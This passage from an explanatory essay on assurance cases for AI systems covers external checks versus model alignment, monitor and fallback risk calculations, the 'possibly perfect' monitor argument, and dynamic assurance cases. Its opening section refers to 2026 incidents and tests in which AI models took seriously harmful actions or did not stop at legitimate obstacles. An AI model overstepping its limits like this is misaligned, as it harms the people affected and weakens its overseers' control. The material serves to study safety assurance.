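The incidents bear on a dispute about how far an assurance case should rely on the model. Developers can try to make the model trustworthy ("safe AI"), or treat it as untrustworthy and design the rest of the system to prevent its errors from causing harm ("safe use of AI"). In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers should stop trying to align models and concentrate on safe use.

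*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the claim that strong assurance requires understanding why a system works, which nobody does for a large neural network. Testing cannot make up for this. The paper explains that if a system runs for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years.

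Further training can correct some of a model's faults, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to leave huge numbers of individually rare ones. They therefore want external checks around the model, using conventional software where possible. The 2026 incidents partly support this view, because a properly sealed environment would have kept the models away from real systems regardless of how the models tended to behave.

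The best reply is that an assurance case can rest on an external check only where that check can assess the output. A program can compare a refund with a limit, but it cannot determine whether legal advice is sound or whether an agent should have escalated a complaint. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check for general-purpose agents, and that some external checks will need AI. Where no check can assess the output, the case must rest partly on the model's own dispositions. Anthropic similarly argues that its models should behave appropriately even when other layers of protection fail.

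Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions. A check can evaluate 800 of them and stops 99% of those. The 8 it misses and the 200 it cannot evaluate get through, for a total of 208. Making the check perfect on the 800 would reduce the total only to 200, while halving the number of harmful actions the model proposes would reduce it to 104.

Training seems able to change a model's dispositions. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and this version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence that alignment is not hopeless. But it comes from simulated tests, and nobody can confirm that the model behaves similarly in use. A model that still does serious harm in about a third of deliberately difficult tests also offers weak support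 for a safety case.

Dispositions can also change for commercial reasons. Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of the released Mythos 5, partly because its employees found the model more usable without them. It now considers the omission a mistake. Anyone who relies on a model's dispositions in an assurance case should therefore record which training produced them and repeat the tests after any retraining.

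Bloomfield and Rushby could answer that nobody should give an agent work that can't be checked externally. This would rule out many tasks people want agents for, but it is sensible for irreversible actions. A company might let an agent draft any reply to a customer, but require a person to approve each message and a conventional program to enforce the refund limit. The agent's dispositions would then matter mainly when the person misses an error in a draft.

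## How much confidence monitoring adds to an assurance case

A car maker that fits a light meter and a company that has people approve its agent's emails both rely on the same argument. It has five premises:

1. The assurance case is sound while its assumptions hold.
2. The list of assumptions includes every one that matters.
3. The monitor detects each violation in time.
4. The fallback works from the state in which the trigger starts it.
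5. The monitor and the fallback do not fail from the same cause as the main system.

If all five are true, the system stays acceptably safe when an assumption fails. Engineers can never be certain of any of them, and doubt about some lowers confidence in that conclusion far more than doubt about others.

### Objections and replies

A monitor that checks only assumptions cannot detect a mistake in the rest of the case. If engineers mislabelled the test images, a pedestrian detector may miss too many people on a clear day with a clean lens, while every monitor returns "established". The remedy is to monitor the safety claims as well. This protects against a flaw in the safety case, and would be redundant if the case were sound, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

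Confidence in the case also affects how much a good operating record proves. A failure-free record on its own gives only an even chance that the system will run without failure for as long again. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, it will probably run without failure for another ten times as long. A developer could test for 10,000 hours, run a small fleet for 100,000 hours in its first year, and use that year's record to justify operating for another year. But the initial confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, so this argument may not apply to systems with learned components.

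Nobody can prove that a list of assumptions is complete, but operating experience can put an upper bound on how often unlisted assumptions fail. If such failures occur at random and operators notice all of them, 30,000 hours without one show that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would accumulate those hours in a month. However, operators do not notice every failure, and the count must restart when the cars enter a new city or their detector is retrained.

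A monitor that works exactly as specified can still fail to detect a danger if what it measures is a poor sign of that danger. On the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in 2005, the alternate warning depended on a low level in the tanks feeding the engines. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among all the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. Engineers still have to estimate how often even a better measurement will mislead them.

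Testers usually choose the states from which they test the fallback, whereas a real trigger fires in situations the main system could not handle. Engineers can reduce this gap by testing the fallback from states recorded at real triggers, and by limiting the operational design domain to conditions in which the fallback works. They also have to account for the harm a fallback can cause, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

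Shared causes of failure are especially hard to rule out because a sensible design decision can introduce them. The A340's alternate fuel warning, which never reached the crew, depended on the health of the main fuel computers. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level better. Separate sensors and computers remove some such links, but conditions such as fog can still affect both systems at once.

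### Calculating the remaining risk

Suppose that listed assumptions fail at a rate v, the monitor misses a share m of the violations, and the fallback fails in a share f of the cases that the monitor detects. The rate of uncontained violations is

u = v × [m + (1 − m) × f]

If violations occur once per 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1% of them, and 1% of fallbacks fail, then u is 0.001 × 0.0199, or about 2 per 100,000 hours. Suppose also that unlisted assumptions fail once per 10,000 hours and that nothing detects these failures. The table treats every uncontained violation as harmful.

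| Uncontained violations per 100,000 hours | Listed assumptions | Unlisted assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Monitor misses 1%, fallback fails 1% | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| The same, but the monitor misses nothing | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| The same as the second row, but 5% of violations also disable the monitor | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| The same as the second row, but with half as many unlisted failures | 2 | 5 | 7 |

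Monitoring reduces the risk from listed assumptions by a factor of 50, but the total risk only by a factor of nine. With monitoring in place, a perfect monitor would remove one of the remaining 12 violations, while halving the failures from unlisted assumptions would remove five. A team in this position should stop improving its detector and look for missing assumptions.

The figures are pessimistic because many violations are harmless, such as dusk on an empty road, but they leave out accidents caused by false alarms. The 1% miss rate is also an estimate, and the combined monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues tested were sometimes overconfident by about 18 percentage points.

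### A monitor that may be perfect

The calculation would be more convincing if engineers could justify a very low miss rate without years of testing. Littlewood and Rushby show how a simple enough monitor can help. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. It had to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

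If both channels fail on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that both fail on one in a million. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that this is wrong, because some demands are difficult for every program. Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. But both fail on a hundredth of the difficult demands, which is one in 10,000 of all demands and 100 times the simple product. In general,

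P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the channels' failure rates, and the covariance measures how far they find the same demands difficult. Engineers rarely know the covariance.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by making a different claim about the simple channel. They call it "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Let q_B be the probability that it is imperfect. The reasoning then takes four steps:

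1. The system is safe on a demand if channel A works or channel B is perfect.
2. It can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. Whether B contains a fault is the same on every demand. Once p_A and q_B are known, A's failure on one demand reveals nothing about B's perfection, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

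P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q_B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and engineers are 99% confident that B is perfect, the bound is one in 100,000. The system failure rate in the example above was ten times higher, even though the second channel failed on only one demand in 1,000. Engineers can therefore give a simple monitor more credit than a complex one with an excellent test record, because they can examine all of the simple monitor and perhaps prove it correct.

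Shared causes limit this credit. If A fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether both teams misunderstood the requirements, which would also make B less likely to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × q_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which makes the total about 2 in 100,000 demands. Reducing both p_A and q_B to 1 in 10,000 would shrink their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because C would not change. Further work on either channel would then barely reduce the total unless it also reduced the doubt about what the channels share.

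Littlewood and Rushby also describe a related approach, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that q_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, even if their beliefs about the two channels are not independent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

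Littlewood and Rushby apply the same reasoning to a monitor that watches a continuously running system. The rate of undetected failures is at most the main system's failure rate times the chance that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors. The aircraft guidelines they cite give similar credit by allowing a system that needs level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a level C main channel with a level A monitor.

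False alarms need a separate argument, because the main system cannot prevent the monitor from raising one. Where a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby want either a chance of about one in a million that the monitor is imperfect, or a weaker claim supported by tests showing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms. Such standards cover the monitor's logic but not the choice of what to monitor. The monitor that blanked the displays on American Airlines flight 903 would have met any of them, because it did what its designers had specified.

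There is also little experience estimating the chance of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible, but admit they have little idea what assessors would choose in practice. And the bound is an average. If every car in a fleet has the same monitor, a 1% chance of imperfection means a 1% chance that every car has the fault.

### When the monitor has to be a learned model

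The result helps most when the monitor can be simple. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone controlled by a neural network inside a permitted block of airspace, because it needs only the drone's position. A self-driving car's monitor also needs the positions of other road users, so it cannot avoid the problem of perception.

The car could have a simple emergency brake that works without learned perception, but forward collisions are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic braking systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways ones at junctions. A learned monitor could recognise more dangers, and earlier. However, engineers can't plausibly claim that it is perfect. They can only estimate how often it fails, so they must again consider the covariance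 and whether the scenes that are difficult for the main system are also difficult for the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the two systems fail independently.

They propose using both kinds of monitor in layers, as nuclear plants do. A learned safety layer with its own perception handles most dangers smoothly, and a simple backup handles the rest. As an invented example, suppose the backup alone would brake hard once every 100 hours, and the safety layer prevents nine in ten of these interventions. The car would then brake hard once every 1,000 hours. The assurance case relies on the learned layer only to make hard braking rare, so if that layer performs worse than expected, the car brakes hard more often but the backup still protects it.

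This works for dangers that the simple backup can detect. For others, such as a car approaching from the side, the case must rely on learned perception or the operator must avoid the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing the road. They also propose several simple backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, with a detector that selects the right one. The case then also depends on the detector, though its task may be simple enough to assure.

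### What the case has to argue about the monitor

In work for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) from the safety consultancy Adelard wrote a template for this part of an assurance case. Its top claim is that a learned sensor and its monitor together have a required safety property. Three claims support it: the sensor performs as required, the monitor detects when the system may leave its permitted region, and the recovery action returns the system to that region.

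A side claim must then show that these are enough together. Most of the reasoning belongs there, because the combination can fail even when each part meets its own requirement. For example, a monitor might take two seconds to detect fog, as its specification allows, and the recovery action another three, when the car has only four seconds in total.

The template divides the monitor into three kinds of guard.

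| Guard | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Conditions in which the sensor has known problems, such as poor light | Subtle changes that no single instrument measures |
| Health | Signs of trouble in the learned model, such as an unstable answer | A stable but wrong answer to an unfamiliar input |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits | A wrong output inside the limits |

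One health guard changes the features of an image that most influence the model's answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. The model may give the same wrong answer every time for an unfamiliar object, so this guard can't replace a guard that checks the environment.

Bloomfield and colleagues use no machine learning in their example's guards, because the case needs more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and learned guards may be impossible to verify. They also list defeaters for the guards. A guard may take too long, its confidence measure may not have been validated, or it may become outdated as the sensor ages. An oversensitive guard may make the wider system less safe.

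Another defeater is that the sensor and the guard may both perform poorly in the same situations. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. But suppose half of each sensor's misses are objects absent from all their training data, so that all five miss them. The majority then detects only about 95%, and the miss rate is six times as high. To reduce this dependence, the team can use different types of input or separate computers, or accept some dependence and include it in the calculation.

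The template is useful as a list of what needs evidence, but it doesn't supply the evidence. It also leaves open how to turn the remaining doubts into a level of confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "very much a research topic".

### Dynamic assurance cases

A completed template describes the system as its engineers understood it when they wrote the assurance case. In a dynamic assurance case, software re-evaluates parts of the argument while the system is running. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020) proposes this for autonomous systems with learned components, but the most detailed example concerns conventional software.

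*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for building software that reconfigures itself and updates its own assurance case. The example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure a property of the sea, such as salinity. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. Among the settings that meet both requirements, it should choose the one that best balances energy and speed. If it cannot find a suitable setting within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it must stop.

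Engineers can verify the stopping rule before the mission. They cannot do the same for the measurement and energy requirements, which depend on how the sensors perform at sea, so they leave gaps in the argument for that evidence. In one scenario, the third sensor slows from four measurements a second to one:

1. The software puts the new rate into its model of the vehicle.
2. It calculates the results for 147 settings, made up of 21 speeds and 7 combinations of sensors.
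3. It rejects those that break a requirement and chooses the best of the rest, which uses the first two sensors at 3.2 metres per second.
4. It switches the first sensor on and the third off, then changes speed.
5. It fills the gaps in the argument with the results of the calculation and stores this version of the case.

The vehicle now has an argument for its present configuration instead of one for a sensor that no longer works as before. But the same model produces both the choice of setting and the evidence for it, so an error in the model can affect both. If the model overstates how accurate the sensors are at 3.2 metres per second, the vehicle will take poor measurements while its assurance case looks complete. Only a separate check, such as comparing the measurements with a reference instrument, could reveal the error. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements and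 the rest of the vehicle are correct, so the update restores only part of the case.

In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which engineers attach validation rules to the documents and models that an assurance case cites. During operation, software feeds current data into those models and periodically reruns the rules. The evaluation reports whether the case is still valid but must not take control of the system. In their underwater vehicle, a separate component between the operator and the autopilot is responsible for avoiding obstacles.

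Software that re-evaluates a whole argument is large and may contain faults. Because of this separation, such a fault cannot directly control the vehicle under ACCESS. However, Wei and colleagues allow the vehicle to use the results to return to a safe state. If it does, the evaluation becomes a monitor that triggers action, and a wrong result can cause a needless stop or prevent a necessary one. The assurance case must then cover the evaluation software too.

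### Human judgement and automatic decisions

Rushby, who proposed runtime certification, still calls certification "ultimately a human judgement" that perhaps should not become fully mechanical. He wants runtime checks to add to the work done before deployment, not replace it. In ENTRUST, for example, software can calculate whether a setting uses less than 120 joules, but people had to decide that 120 joules was the right limit and that the model represented the vehicle well enough.

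But people cannot make every decision in time. An underwater vehicle may have no contact with its operator during a mission, and a car may have about a second to respond. Waiting for someone to review the assurance case would leave the system operating under an argument that may no longer apply.

People can instead make the judgement in advance by approving the argument's structure, the models, the permitted settings and the action to take if the software cannot complete the argument. The software then only checks whether the approved conditions hold. ENTRUST's two-second rule works this way, and it limits what the vehicle can do while its case is incomplete. At the example's top speed of 5 metres per second, the vehicle would travel 10 metres before it had to begin stopping.

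When there is more time, Calinescu and colleagues suggest that operators could use the updated case to decide whether to approve a major reconfiguration. This makes sense only if such requests are rare, because operators can be overloaded, as Waymo's were in the San Francisco power cut. A workable division is to let the software choose among approved settings and restrict the system on its own, but require a person to approve anything outside those limits, such as a new area of sea or a higher energy allowance.
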